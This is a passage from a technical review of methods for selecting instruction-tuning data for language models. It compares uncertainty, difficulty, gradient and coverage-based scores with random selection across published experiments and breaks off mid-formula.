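Selecting tasks by uncertainty beat random selection at every size, each time in four of the five seeds. The gain was small but useful, as 272 uncertain tasks did slightly better than 340 random ones. Most of the gain came from classification tasks, where it averaged 1.1 points, compared with 0.4 on tasks with free-text answers. Selecting the tasks with the highest perplexity (the exponential of the model's average loss per token) did worse than random selection at every size.

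A separate test supports interpreting the score as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. After Kung and colleagues trained a model on four word-analogy tasks, the score fell by 0.039 on four unseen analogy tasks but by only 0.002 on 620 unrelated tasks. They also found that adding "difficult" tasks, which have a stable score but a low answer probability, brought no benefit, however many they added.

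They repeated the comparison with single instructions from Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions with answers written by an OpenAI model. They trained Meta's LLaMA-7B on subsets of 1,000 to 16,000 examples and matched the subsets by answer length, a control that most later studies lack. Human raters compared the models' answers to 252 test prompts. At 1,000 training examples, the raters preferred the model trained on uncertainty-selected examples 101 times and the one trained on random examples 88 times. The margins at 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 examples were 8, 11 and 9 prompts. All four margins favour the method, but each is smaller than coin tosses would typically produce. With ChatGPT as judge, the advantage shrank from 24 prompts at 1,000 examples to zero at 16,000.

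### How much the instruction helps

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *From Quantity to Quality*, introduced what became the standard difficulty score for single examples. Their Instruction-Following Difficulty divides the average loss per answer token with the instruction by the average loss without it:

$$\text{IFD} = \frac{L(\text{answer}\mid\text{instruction})}{L(\text{answer})}.$$

Two examples with the same loss on the bare answer can differ widely:

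| Loss with instruction | Loss without | Ratio | Typical token probability, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 2.0 | 0.60 | 0.14, rising to 0.30 |
| 1.9 | 2.0 | 0.95 | 0.14, rising to 0.15 |

In the first row, the instruction more than doubles the typical probability of an answer token, so the model can already use it. In the second row, the instruction barely helps, so the example ranks as difficult. A ratio above 1 means the answer is harder to predict with the instruction than without it. Li, Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the answer does not match the instruction. They drop those examples and keep the remaining ones with the highest ratios.

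Dividing the loss with the instruction by the loss on the answer alone changes the ranking considerably. One Alpaca example asks for a short description of the coronavirus, and the instruction lowers the loss only from 0.761 to 0.696, a ratio of 0.91. Another asks which emotion a tweet expresses, and the instruction lowers the loss on the answer, "Frustration", from 6.593 to 0.601, a ratio of 0.09. Without this division, a selection rule would hardly distinguish the two, because their losses with the instruction are nearly the same.

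Later papers vary in how they compute the score. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) defines it as a ratio of perplexities, which depends on the difference between the two losses instead of their quotient. Losses of 0.1 and 0.2 give a loss ratio of 0.50, while losses of 1.9 and 2.0 give 0.95, but both pairs have a perplexity ratio of 0.90. Both versions place the same examples above 1, but they can rank the examples below 1 differently.

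Li, Zhang and colleagues first trained LLaMA-7B briefly on 1,000 varied examples so that it could follow instructions, then used it to compute the difficulty ratio for the examples in Alpaca. They trained a fresh model on the top-scoring 5%. On 100 test prompts, human raters preferred this model to one trained on all of Alpaca 49 times and preferred the full-data model 26 times. It beat a model trained on a random 5% by 58 to 19, a gap far larger than chance variation in the ratings would produce. It also beat a model trained on examples with high plain loss, by 76 to 9. The researchers report no repeated training runs, so the variation between random subsets is unknown.

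The advantage was smaller on benchmarks. On four standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, the model trained on the selected 5% averaged 52.1, compared with 50.6 for the random 5%. The model trained on the examples with the lowest ratios, whose answers human raters had rejected by 87 to 5, scored 50.8, slightly above random. Answer length may explain why the ratings and benchmarks differ. Many of the top-ranked examples are requests to write stories, essays and lists, while the bottom-ranked ones are largely requests to edit or classify a sentence. A model trained on stories and essays learns to give long, full answers, which raters may like even if the model is no more capable. On WizardLM, a pool of harder instructions, raters preferred the model trained on the top 10% to the one trained on the full dataset by only 37 to 31, and it scored 1.2 points lower on the benchmarks.

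However, length cannot be the whole explanation. In *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) re-tested the score using only benchmarks with checkable answers, and it beat random selection in five of six settings.

The 5% comparison also leaves out the compute used for scoring. Two passes over each of 52,002 examples come to about 104,000 forward passes, and the brief preliminary training adds the equivalent of 3,000. Three epochs on the selected 2,600 examples take the equivalent of 23,400. With the same total compute, a developer could train for three epochs on about 14,500 random examples, or 28% of Alpaca, but the largest random subset Li, Zhang and colleagues tested was 15%. A follow-up method, Superfiltering, avoids most of the scoring compute by calculating the ratio with GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019. This works because weak and strong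 models rank examples similarly. The choice of scorer still matters, because when Li, Zhang and colleagues used a model already trained on all of Alpaca, training on the top 5% or 10% no longer beat training on the full dataset.

*Importance-Aware Data Selection for Efficient LLM Instruction Tuning* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the most similar other example from the pool, with its answer, as the extra context before the prompt. The score is the loss with this demonstration minus the loss without it. Jiang and colleagues favour examples where the demonstration raises the loss, reasoning that the model cannot do the task even with help. Li, Zhang and colleagues, who use a different context, discard examples on which it raises the loss. A wrong answer would often raise Jiang and colleagues' score too. With 520 Alpaca examples, 1% of the pool, their LLaMA-2 7B model averaged 56.2 on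 the benchmarks over three repeats, against 55.3 for the full dataset. They also trained on random subsets of the same sizes.

### Asking the model to rate its own data

SelectIT, a 2024 method by Liangxin Liu and colleagues, uses the model's uncertainty about the quality of a training example rather than about how to do the task. The model rates each example, and the method derives a score from the probabilities of the output tokens. It repeats the rating with differently worded prompts to make the score more robust. An example could therefore get a high rating with little uncertainty even if the model has nothing left to learn from it.

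Li, Wang and colleagues re-tested SelectIT and found that it did worse than random selection in all six settings, by 0.2 to 2.7 points. They ran the published code with its recommended settings and averaged the results over five seeds. They had a competing method of their own, but the difficulty ratio, another rival, did well in the same tests, so a general bias against rival methods seems unlikely. The answers SelectIT chose were short, averaging 115 tokens, compared with 317 for the difficulty ratio.

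### Gradients from a small ensemble

The scores so far assess the model at one moment. In January 2026, Yuan, Yue and colleagues, in *Uncertainty-Aware Gradient Signal-to-Noise Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, measured what happens to an example during training. They take GPT-2 as a cheap stand-in for the large model and attach five adapters, small sets of extra weights that learn while the original weights stay fixed. The adapters start from different random values, so together they form an ensemble. For each example the method records the length of the gradient after the first and second epochs. If $G_1$ and $G_2$ are the averages over the five adapters and $V_2$ is the variance among them in the second epoch, the score is

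$$u = \frac{G_1 - G_2}{G_1}\cdot\frac{1}{V_2},$$

apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero. The first factor is large when the ensemble has learned much of the example. The second is small when the adapters still disagree, which Yuan and colleagues take as a sign of noise or ambiguity. This reverses the usual rule in active learning, where disagreement is a reason to select an example.

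As a side effect, the formula favours examples whose gradients were small from the start, which are often the easy ones. This happens because the variance depends on the overall size of the gradients, while the first factor does not. Suppose the average gradient of example A falls from 10 to 5, and the five adapters end at 4, 4.5, 5, 5.5 and 6. The variance is 0.5 and the score is 1.0. Example B starts at 1.0 and falls to 0.9, and its adapters end at 0.72, 0.81, 0.90, 0.99 and 1.08. The adapters disagree equally in both cases relative to their averages, and B's average gradient has fallen by only 10%, compared with 50% for A. Yet B scores 6.2, because its variance is only 0.016.

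Yuan and colleagues selected 5%, 10% and 15% of Alpaca and of Alpaca-GPT4, which has the same instructions with answers from GPT-4. They trained LLaMA-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and had two judge models compare each with a model trained on the full pool. A result of 1 means that wins and losses cancel out. These are the results at 10% when all the model's weights were trained:

| Pool and model size | Random | Superfiltering | Gradient score |
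|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, 7B | 0.95 | 1.08 | 1.16 |
| Alpaca, 13B | 0.98 | 1.09 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca-GPT4, 7B | 0.97 | 1.04 | 1.06 |
| Alpaca-GPT4, 13B | 0.93 | 1.12 | 1.13 |

Both scores clearly beat random selection, but the gradient score adds little to the simpler ratio. With 298 test prompts, a difference of 0.02 is about six prompts, and Yuan and colleagues report no repeat runs with different seeds. At 15% in the last setting, Superfiltering reached 1.15 and the gradient score only 1.01.

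Five annotators compared the 10% models with full-data models, but not with models trained on randomly selected data. Their preferences split 44 to 37 and 49 to 43, margins that chance could easily produce. Yuan and colleagues also point out that the training loss falls faster on their subsets than on Superfiltering's. This is weak evidence of better data, because we would expect the same from easier examples.

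### Disagreement among sampled answers

Li, Wang and colleagues' own method, published in April 2026, avoids comparison with a single reference answer, since many instructions have several good ones. The model writes five answers to each prompt at a high sampling temperature, which makes unlikely words more common. The method turns each answer into a vector of length 1 by averaging the model's internal activations, and then computes two quantities:

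$$D = 1 - \|\mu\|^2, \qquad I = 1 - \frac{\gamma_1}{\sum_j \gamma_j}.$$

The spread $D$ depends on the average vector $\mu$ and is zero when all the answers coincide. The $\gamma_j$ measure how much the answers vary along each independent direction, with $\gamma_1$ the largest, so $I$ is high when they differ in several directions. The final score is $0.6D + 0.4I$. Three idealised cases show its behaviour:

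| Five sampled answers | $D$ | $I$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Three of one kind, two of an unrelated kind | 0.48 | 0 | 0.29 |
| Five unrelated answers | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.78 |

The formula scores a clean split between two answers much lower than five unrelated answers, because two answers vary along only one direction. This fits poorly with Li, Wang and colleagues' interpretation of high scores as competition between a few plausible answers. An open request for a story could easily score higher than a yes-or-no question on which the model's answers are evenly split. Even so, mathematics and questions with fixed options made up a larger share of the selected subset than of the pool, and writing made up a smaller share.

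The method protects coverage by grouping the prompts into 1,000 clusters by meaning and taking the highest-scoring prompts from each, in proportion to the cluster's size. In the experiments, the method selected 10,000 examples from each of three pools. The third pool, CoT, contains worked reasoning. The table shows averages over six benchmarks and five seeds.

| Pool and model | All data | Random | SelectIT | Difficulty ratio | Answer divergence |
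|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-GPT4, Llama 3 8B | 47.2 | 46.1 | 45.4 | 48.9 | **50.9** |
| WizardLM, Llama 3 8B | 49.6 | 48.0 | 45.4 | 50.2 | **51.7** |
| CoT, Llama 3 8B | 40.2 | 38.7 | 36.9 | 44.3 | **45.1** |
| Alpaca-GPT4, Qwen2.5 7B | 64.0 | 66.8 | 65.5 | 67.2 | **69.1** |
| WizardLM, Qwen2.5 7B | 63.3 | 64.7 | 63.7 | 64.1 | **67.6** |
| CoT, Qwen2.5 7B | 59.4 | 60.1 | 60.0 | 61.8 | **62.7** |

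This is the best-controlled evidence here that an uncertainty score can beat random selection on instruction data. The gains of 2.3 to 6.5 points do not depend on a judge's preferences. But changing the method's configuration can erase its advantage. On Alpaca-GPT4 with Llama 3, random selection scores 46.1, while the method scores 45.2 with 200 clusters, 45.9 with 2,000, and about 43.8 with $D$ or $I$ alone. Sampling ten answers instead of five gives 45.7, although more samples should make the estimate of disagreement more precise. This sensitivity suggests that part of the gain in this setting comes from tuning on the benchmarks, but the wins in the other five settings make it unlikely that tuning explains all the gains.

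It is also unclear what the score measures. Llama 3 did almost as well when trained on examples selected by Qwen2.5 (50.2) as on examples it selected itself (50.9). If the score identified gaps in a particular model's knowledge, the choice of scoring model should matter more. The score may instead identify kinds of prompts that help most models.

The starting models matter too, because their developers had already instruction-tuned both. With Qwen2.5, training on all the data gave worse results than training on a random subset in every pool. When more training does harm, a subset can score well just because it changes the model less. Scores for the original models, before this fine-tuning, would have helped to show whether that happened here.

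### Prompts at the edge of the model's knowledge

Disagreement between answers can also mean that the model cannot answer the prompt. The problem is worse when the model writes its own prompts, because nobody has checked that they are reasonable. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) proposes a score for this case called kernel boundary uncertainty. In each of five rounds, the model writes 2,000 prompts aimed at its weaker skills, the method selects 500, and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini verifies the answers.

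The score uses ten sampled answers per prompt. Each pair of answers has a similarity $K_{ij}$ between 0 and 1, computed from text embeddings. Each answer also has a weight $w_i$, which is higher if the model finds the answer more probable, and the weights sum to 1. The published formula uses matrices, but it simplifies to

$$U = -\log\sum_{i,j} w_i w_j K_{ij}^2.$$

$U$ is low when the probable answers resemble each other. Suppose nine answers agree and the tenth is unrelated. With equal weights, $U$ is 0.20. If the tenth answer's average log-probability per token is 2.5 lower than the others', its weight drops from 0.10 to 0.015 and $U$ falls to 0.03. Weighting by probability therefore keeps one improbable answer from making the prompt look uncertain.

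The method then keeps only prompts between the 20th and 80th percentiles of uncertainty. Luo, Huang and colleagues argue that the model is either right or confidently wrong on prompts below that range. Prompts above it probably require knowledge that the model never acquired in pretraining and that fine-tuning cannot easily supply.

As defined, the similarity measure reflects how the answers cluster but not how far apart they are, because it divides distances by the median distance between answers to the same prompt. Ten paraphrases at equal distances from one another therefore score 0.84, the same as ten contradictory answers at equal distances from one another.

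Across five models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, the complete procedure beat the best competing one by 0.6 to 0.9 points on average over four reasoning benchmarks. Luo, Huang and colleagues used three seeds and exact matching where possible, with a judge model only for answers in a different format. Their tests with Llama 3 8B show how much each part contributes:

| Version | Average accuracy |
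|---|---|
| Complete procedure | 45.2 |
| Keep the 40th to 100th percentiles | 44.7 |
| Keep the lowest 60% | 44.6 |
| No weighting by probability | 44.6 |
| Token entropy instead of the new score | 43.9 |
| No targeting of weak skills | 43.2 |

Excluding the most uncertain prompts seems to help, but only by half a point, and that comparison also removes prompts between the 20th and 40th percentiles. Targeting weak skills when writing the prompts matters more than any detail of the selection. The experiments lack the most direct test of the score, which would be training on 500 prompts drawn at random from the same 2,000. The middle band holds about 1,200 of those prompts, so a random draw would overlap with it heavily.

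### When the answers have yet to be written

In most of these experiments the answers already existed, so selection could save only compute. Selection could save much more when people still have to write the answers. The score can then use only the prompt and the model's own output, which rules out the difficulty ratio and the gradient score.

| Score | Needs a written answer | Random baseline | Repeated seeds | Evaluation without a judge model |
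|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt sensitivity (Kung and colleagues) | no | yes | five, in the main experiment | word overlap, human raters |
| Difficulty ratio (Li, Zhang and colleagues) | yes | yes | none reported | benchmarks, human raters |
| Demonstration loss (Jiang and colleagues) | yes | yes | three | benchmarks |
| SelectIT, as re-tested in 2026 | yes | yes | five | benchmarks |
| Gradient score (Yuan and colleagues) | yes | yes | none reported | human raters, against full data only |
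| Answer divergence (Li, Wang and colleagues) | no | yes | five | benchmarks |
| Kernel boundary uncertainty (Luo, Huang and colleagues) | no | not from the same prompts | three | exact match where possible |

In 2024, Bhatt and colleagues used experimental design to reduce the number of labeled examples needed for fine-tuning. Their approach chooses all the prompts at once, before anyone writes an answer, based on the model's uncertainty, the diversity of the prompts, or both. This avoids the repeated retraining of active learning. They reported that on generative tasks it matched the performance of random selection at half the annotation cost.

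Kung and colleagues trained on 200 answers per task, so reaching the same quality with 272 tasks instead of 340 would save roughly 13,600 written answers. Scoring the 620 candidate tasks takes about 124,000 forward passes of a small model in the first round, which is very little work compared with writing those answers. The saving is hypothetical because the answers already existed, and it comes from a pool that researchers had already cleaned.

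Raw user prompts would be a harder test, because sampled answers also disagree when a request is vague or leaves out something essential. Li, Wang and colleagues name this as a limitation of their score. A person cannot write a good answer to such a prompt either, so the developer pays for a label from which the model learns little.

The number of answers is also an imperfect measure of the work needed to write them. In Li, Wang and colleagues' comparison, the answers selected by the difficulty ratio were 2.8 times as long as those selected by SelectIT. If scoring unanswered prompts led to longer answers to the same degree, 10,000 selected prompts could take far longer to answer than 10,000 random ones. A fair comparison would therefore allow as many hours of writing for the random prompts as for the selected ones.

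## Large-scale tests of instruction-data selection against random choice

Researchers typically test a new selection method on a pool of at most 200,000 examples, while developers of deployed models often choose from millions. Since 2024, several groups have re-run published methods on larger or more varied pools, where scores based on loss or uncertainty mostly failed to beat random selection. The methods that beat random selection either compared examples with a known target task or spread their choices evenly over the pool.

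### Pools of up to a million examples

Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, tested selection methods on two pools of data. OpenHermes 2.5 has over a million examples, most of them written by models, from 16 sources. WildChat contains conversations between real users and ChatGPT, and the researchers kept the 440,000 in English. They used each method to select 10,000 examples, then trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B on them. They drew five random subsets for comparison.

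Four of the methods score examples one at a time: the difficulty ratio, SelectIT, plain loss, and LESS, which favours examples whose gradients resemble those of a target task. The other two select for variety. DiverseEvol adds examples that lie far from those already chosen, and ZIP selects texts that together compress poorly and so contain little repetition. The table shows averages over tests of reasoning, mathematics, coding, knowledge and instruction following.

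| Method | OpenHermes, Qwen2 | OpenHermes, Llama 3 | WildChat, Qwen2 | WildChat, Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, average of five | 58.1 | 53.0 | 59.2 | 53.4 |
| Random, lowest to highest | 57.0–59.3 | 51.6–54.0 | 58.5–59.6 | 52.8–54.4 |
| Difficulty ratio | 55.1 | 48.7 | 57.4 | 53.1 |
| SelectIT | 58.0 | 51.8 | 58.7 | 51.2 |
| Highest loss | 54.0 | 47.6 | 60.4 | 54.1 |
| LESS | 55.5 | 50.8 | 53.8 | 53.5 |
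| DiverseEvol | 59.6 | 53.5 | 59.7 | 52.1 |
| ZIP | 58.8 | 52.9 | 60.5 | 54.6 |
| Longest examples in each cluster | 58.2 | 56.2 | 58.6 | 55.5 |

In 24 comparisons with random selection, the six methods beat the best random draw five times and did worse than the worst draw ten times. No method beat the random average by more than 1.5 points, while two random draws from the same pool could differ by 2.4 points. A study that used only one random subset could therefore have reported either a gain or a loss for several of these methods.

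Xia and colleagues also ran significance tests, and no method came close to a significant gain. Those tests are weak evidence because they pooled benchmarks with scores from about 33 to 83, and differences that large would hide a real gain of two points. Two methods were also at a disadvantage. LESS needs a target task, but Xia and colleagues gave it 1,000 random examples instead. They also had to simplify DiverseEvol because the original would have needed over a terabyte of memory.

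They then clustered OpenHermes and took the highest-scoring examples from each cluster. This raised the loss-based method's average score from 47.6 to 52.5 with Llama 3 and from 54.0 to 57.2 with Qwen2. The other three methods improved less or not at all, and all four still averaged below random selection with both models.

### Length as a substitute for informativeness

The method in the last row of the table scores examples by counting their tokens, so it needs no model. With Llama 3, it beat the random average by 3.2 and 2.2 points, more than any of the six published methods did. With Qwen2, it did almost the same as the random average.

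Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Long Is More for Alignment*, had proposed an even simpler rule, training on the 1,000 examples with the longest answers. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the examples this rule selected from Alpaca and compared it with a model trained on LIMA, a set of 1,000 examples that researchers had picked and partly written by hand. GPT-4, as judge, preferred the model trained on long answers in 46.3% of cases and the LIMA model in 28.3%. Human raters, told to ignore length, preferred the long-answer model to one trained on all of Alpaca in 71% of 425 comparisons.

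Judges' tendency to favour long answers does not fully explain the result. When Zhao and colleagues forced the rival models to write at least 150 tokens, the judges still preferred the model trained on long answers. LIMA's answers are also more than twice as long as the selected ones. However, the main comparisons include no model trained on 1,000 random examples, so they do not show how much of the gain over the full dataset comes from choosing long answers.

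GPT-3.5 had rated most of these long examples 3.5 out of 5 for quality. AlpaGasus, which filters by the same kind of rating, keeps only examples rated 4.5 or higher. The two selection rules therefore chose almost entirely different examples.

Answer length complicates the evidence for every other score. A thousand long answers contain more text to learn from than a thousand random ones, so a score that favours length can look like a measure of informativeness. Xia and colleagues' loss score sums over tokens, so it grows with length. A random baseline matched for length, like the one Kung and colleagues used, would separate the effect of length from that of informativeness, but none of the large re-tests includes one.

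### Results that change with the set-up

*Chasing Random* (Diddee and Ippolito, 2024) examined whether a selection method that works in one setting also works in a similar one. It tested four strategies on LLaMA-7B: AlpaGasus, choosing the longest answers, the difficulty ratio, and DEITA, which rates examples with a trained scorer and skips candidates that resemble those already chosen. The tests covered over 60 configurations, combining these strategies with four instruction datasets of 15,000 to 196,000 examples and budgets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples.

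On AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares answers to open-ended prompts, only DEITA consistently beat random selection, and its lead shrank as the budget grew. On Dolly, a dataset written by Databricks employees, the difficulty ratio was the best strategy at a smaller budget but the worst at 10,000 examples. A developer who ran a small pilot at that smaller budget would have chosen the worst strategy for the larger one.

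The ranking also depended on the benchmark. Random selection came last on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, but was competitive on the average of seven similar tests. Scores on AlpacaEval and IFEval, which checks whether answers meet explicit requirements, were barely correlated at small budgets and almost negatively correlated at large ones. Some of this variation is probably noise, because the AlpacaEval comparisons used 300 prompts, and with that many, chance alone typically moves a win rate by about 3 points.

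### A method that beat random selection

In the largest of these tests, *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that one method clearly did best. They collected all the data that the developers of Tülu 2, an open instruction-tuned model, had considered before reducing it. The pool has 5.8 million examples, 71% of them from a single source.

Their best method, RDS+, compares each training example with a few "query" examples from the target task. It runs each example through the language model and averages the model's internal activations into a vector, giving later tokens more weight because they reflect more of the text. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. RDS+ then cycles through the query examples, adding the most similar unused training example for each, until the subset is full.

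In the first two columns below, each method picked a separate set of 10,000 examples for each of seven tasks. In the third, each method picked one set of 326,000 examples for all seven. Every score is Llama 2 7B's average over the seven tasks.

| Method | 10,000 of 200,000 | 10,000 of 5.8 million | 326,000 of 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 40.9 | 40.7 | 44.5 |
| Random, balanced across sources | 42.2 | 41.1 | 47.5 |
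| Highest loss | 34.2 | 30.4 | 36.6 |
| Middle loss | 39.4 | 38.9 | 41.3 |
| Difficulty ratio | 38.7 | 35.8 | 35.7 |
| LESS | 44.2 | not run | not run |
| RDS+ | **46.4** | **50.5** | **50.9** |

A larger pool should help any good selection rule because it contains more good examples. When the pool grew, RDS+ gained 4 points, while the loss-based scores and the difficulty ratio performed worse. If a score favors the wrong property, selecting from a larger pool can yield more extreme cases of that property.

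The model trained on the 326,000 examples chosen by the difficulty ratio scored 57.4 on AlpacaEval, well above the 43.2 for balanced random selection. But on SQuAD, which asks for short answers from a given passage, it scored 17.0, compared with 87.9 for balanced random selection. SQuAD is scored by matching words, so part of this gap may come from long-winded answers rather than wrong ones.

RDS+ measures neither uncertainty nor difficulty, and it depends on good query examples. When Ivison and colleagues used prompts from Arena Hard, a set of demanding chatbot requests, as queries instead of task examples, the average score on the Tülu 2 pool barely fell, from 50.9 to 50.4. On the newer Tülu 3 pool, with Llama 3.1 8B and 939,000 selected examples, the same change lowered the average from 76.1 to 67.3, below the 74.7 for balanced random selection. Even with task examples as queries, RDS+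 beat balanced random selection on that pool by only 1.4 points, and its score came from a single training run.

### Difficulty against coverage

Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026), in *Rethinking Data Selection*, tried to explain why random selection is so hard to beat. Their paper, from November 2026, tests five difficulty scores, most of which come from research on classifiers:

- Perplexity is high when the model finds the answer improbable.
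- Confidence is the average probability of the correct answer over the training epochs, and a low value counts as hard.
- Variability is the standard deviation of that probability between epochs.
- Variance of gradients (VoG) measures how much an example's gradients change during training.
- Pointwise V-information compares a model trained on the full examples with one trained on the answers alone. An example counts as hard if seeing the question hardly helps.

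The experiments used Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B, fine-tuned on three multiple-choice datasets: Social IQa, CommonsenseQA and CosmosQA. Training on each dataset raises accuracy by at least 10 points, so accuracy can differ between subsets. The subsets held between 1% and 75% of the data.

Random selection was competitive throughout and often the best method. Variability did well on Social IQa with both models, and VoG did well on the other two datasets. With most methods, including random selection, accuracy stopped rising by the time the subset reached half the data, so the datasets are highly redundant. An earlier abstract of *Rethinking Data Selection* stated that difficulty scores "always fall behind" random selection, but the November version reports only that they often fail to beat it.

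Pandia and colleagues suspected that difficult examples come from a narrow part of the dataset. To measure this, they represented each example by the untrained model's last internal state and grouped the examples into clusters. Let $P(j)$ be the share of the full dataset in cluster $j$, and $Q(j)$ the share of the chosen subset. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with their average $M = (P+Q)/2$:

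$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_j P(j)\log\frac{P(j)}{M(j)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_j Q(j)\log\frac{Q(j)}{M(j)}.$$

It is zero when the subset has the same mixture of clusters as the dataset, and reaches 0.69 when the two share no cluster. Suppose a dataset falls into four clusters of equal size:

| Shares of the four clusters in the subset | Divergence |
|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 0 |
| 70%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 0.11 |
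| 100%, 0%, 0%, 0% | 0.38 |

Because the result depends on the number of clusters, Pandia and colleagues averaged it over many cluster counts and ten random seeds. Random subsets had the lowest divergence for every dataset, model and subset size. Subsets that matched the dataset more closely tended to produce more accurate models. Across methods and sizes, the rank correlation between divergence and accuracy ranged from −0.71 to −0.90 in the six combinations of model and dataset.

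These correlations probably overstate the effect of coverage, because they pool subsets of different sizes. A large subset contains more training data and cannot differ much from the full dataset. In the four-cluster example, a subset with 25% of the data can come entirely from one cluster, for a divergence of 0.38, while a subset with 75% can at worst miss one cluster, for a divergence of 0.10. Size would therefore produce a negative correlation even if coverage had no effect. Pandia and colleagues also state that they have not established causality.

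Pandia and colleagues tested coverage more directly by changing it on purpose. Their selector ignores difficulty. It makes as many clusters as it needs examples and draws one example at random from each. On the three question-answering datasets, it generally did better than VoG, the best difficulty score, and about as well as random selection. Its accuracy also rose more steadily with subset size.

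They then took the highest-perplexity example from each cluster instead of a random one, which kept the spread over clusters the same and changed only the difficulty. This brought no noticeable gain and lowered accuracy in some of the smallest subsets. D² Pruning, a published method that balances difficulty with diversity, also did poorly on two of the three datasets when the subsets were small. The within-cluster comparison gives better evidence than the correlation did that difficulty itself was not helping, although the highest-perplexity examples may also include more errors.

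The last experiment used one model, OLMo 2 7B, and 50,000 examples from Tülu 3, a mixture of mathematics, code, conversation and other material. The figures below average the reported scores on MMLU, BBH (hard reasoning problems) and HumanEval (Python programming). Training on all 50,000 examples gives 52.2.

| Share of data | Random | Cluster selector | Perplexity | Confidence | Variability | VoG |
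|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 46.4 | **46.9** | 26.5 | 40.9 | 28.0 | 45.7 |
| 5% | **48.8** | 47.7 | 46.2 | 46.1 | 47.7 | 46.7 |
| 10% | 47.1 | **49.1** | 47.8 | 47.3 | 47.7 | 46.2 |
| 15% | 49.3 | **50.2** | 47.7 | 46.4 | 47.1 | 46.3 |
| 25% | 49.1 | **50.4** | 47.1 | 46.5 | 46.8 | 47.3 |

The cluster selector beat random selection at four of the five sizes, by 0.7 points on average over all five. Pandia and colleagues don't report the spread between runs for this experiment, but the noise seems considerable, because random selection scored 36.5 on HumanEval with 5% of the data, 31.1 with 10% and 36.4 with 15%. The cluster selector's advantage is therefore plausible but small. It is clearer that the difficulty scores did worse than random selection. With 1% of the data, selecting by perplexity gave a BBH score of 11.5, compared with 47.4 for random selection.

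The selector takes one example from every cluster, whether the cluster contains 5 examples or 500, so it gives rare material more weight than a random sample would. Its advantage therefore probably doesn't come from matching the dataset more closely, either. The balanced random baseline on the Tülu 2 pool does something similar with sources, and it gained 3 points at 326,000 examples. On a mixed pool, spreading the choices evenly may be more useful than reproducing the original proportions.

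### The cost of scoring

In these comparisons, random selection gets as many training examples as the other methods, but no extra compute to match what they use for scoring. Yin and Rush trained over 600 models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, to see which methods improve results enough to justify that extra compute. Each method used a few dozen to a few hundred examples of the target task to select training data from a pool of 96 million tokens.

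LESS was consistently the best method when only training compute counted. But scoring the pool by LESS with a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 1.8 times as much compute as training a model of that size on the entire pool for one epoch. Perplexity scoring takes about a third of the compute of such an epoch. When scoring compute was included, simple word matching and a small embedding model beat both methods for models of 7 and 13 billion parameters.

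The compute-heavy methods became worthwhile when a 7-billion-parameter model chose data for a 70-billion-parameter one. Yin and Rush estimate from their fitted curves that the trained model should be about 5 times as large as the scoring model for perplexity-based selection to be worthwhile, and 10 times as large for gradient-based selection. Reusing the scores across target tasks also helps. On MMLU, LESS beat the methods that use less compute once its own compute was spread over 20 tasks with a 7-billion-parameter model, and over 10 tasks with a 13-billion-parameter one.

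RDS+ has to process the whole pool too. By Ivison and colleagues' compute formula, selecting 326,000 of 5.8 million examples and training on them takes as much compute as training on about 2.3 million random ones. They found that selection starts to beat random choice for the same compute when the selected set is roughly this large. A smaller scoring model could reduce the compute needed. In a test on 100,000 examples, the average score across eight trained models was 61.9 with a 1.5-billion-parameter selector and 63.0 with the 7-billion-parameter one.

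Several difficulty scores can save almost no compute. Confidence, variability and VoG require training on the full dataset first, and pointwise V-information requires doing so twice. Pandia and colleagues' cluster selector needs one forward pass per example.

Diddee and Ippolito found that scoring Alpaca with the difficulty ratio cost $111 in rented hardware, while training on all of Alpaca cost $16. Most of that difference must come from slow code, since two forward passes per example should take less than a quarter of the compute of three training epochs. Scoring with DEITA cost $34, and scoring with AlpaGasus cost about $13.

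### Selection for a known task

RDS+ and LESS differ in how they represent examples and in how they use the similarities between them to select data. Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, tested these two choices separately. For each of five target tasks, they selected 500 to 10,000 examples from a Tülu 2 pool using only 8 to 81 query examples. They trained Llama 2 7B with three seeds.

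To compare representations, they sorted the pool into ten bands by distance from the query examples and trained on 500 examples from each band. The model's loss on the query examples rose consistently with distance only when they used LESS's gradients. With RDS+ and with a separate embedding model, the correlation was weak, and the farthest band sometimes gave the lowest loss. Yet on four of the five tasks, the nearest band by the embedding model led to better test scores than the nearest band by LESS, so a low loss did not guarantee good answers.

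The rule for picking examples also mattered. LESS originally ranked each candidate by its similarity to the closest query example. This rule did worse than the others on three of the five tasks, possibly because the chosen examples all resembled a few of the queries. Taking turns among the queries, as RDS+ does, worked best at small budgets. Coverage therefore seems to matter even when the target is known, though here it means covering the target task.

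Random selection usually lost to the targeted methods at small budgets and caught up at larger ones. Nayak and colleagues offer a theorem to explain this. Let $B$ be the number of selected examples and $W$ the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance that examples in one set must move to turn it into another. Under strong assumptions, including a convex training loss, the advantage of the subset $S^*$ closest to the query examples over a random one is, with high probability, at most

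$$C\left[C_d\,\Delta\,B^{-1/d} + \Delta\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2B}} + W(\text{pool},\text{queries}) + W(S^*,\text{queries})\right].$$

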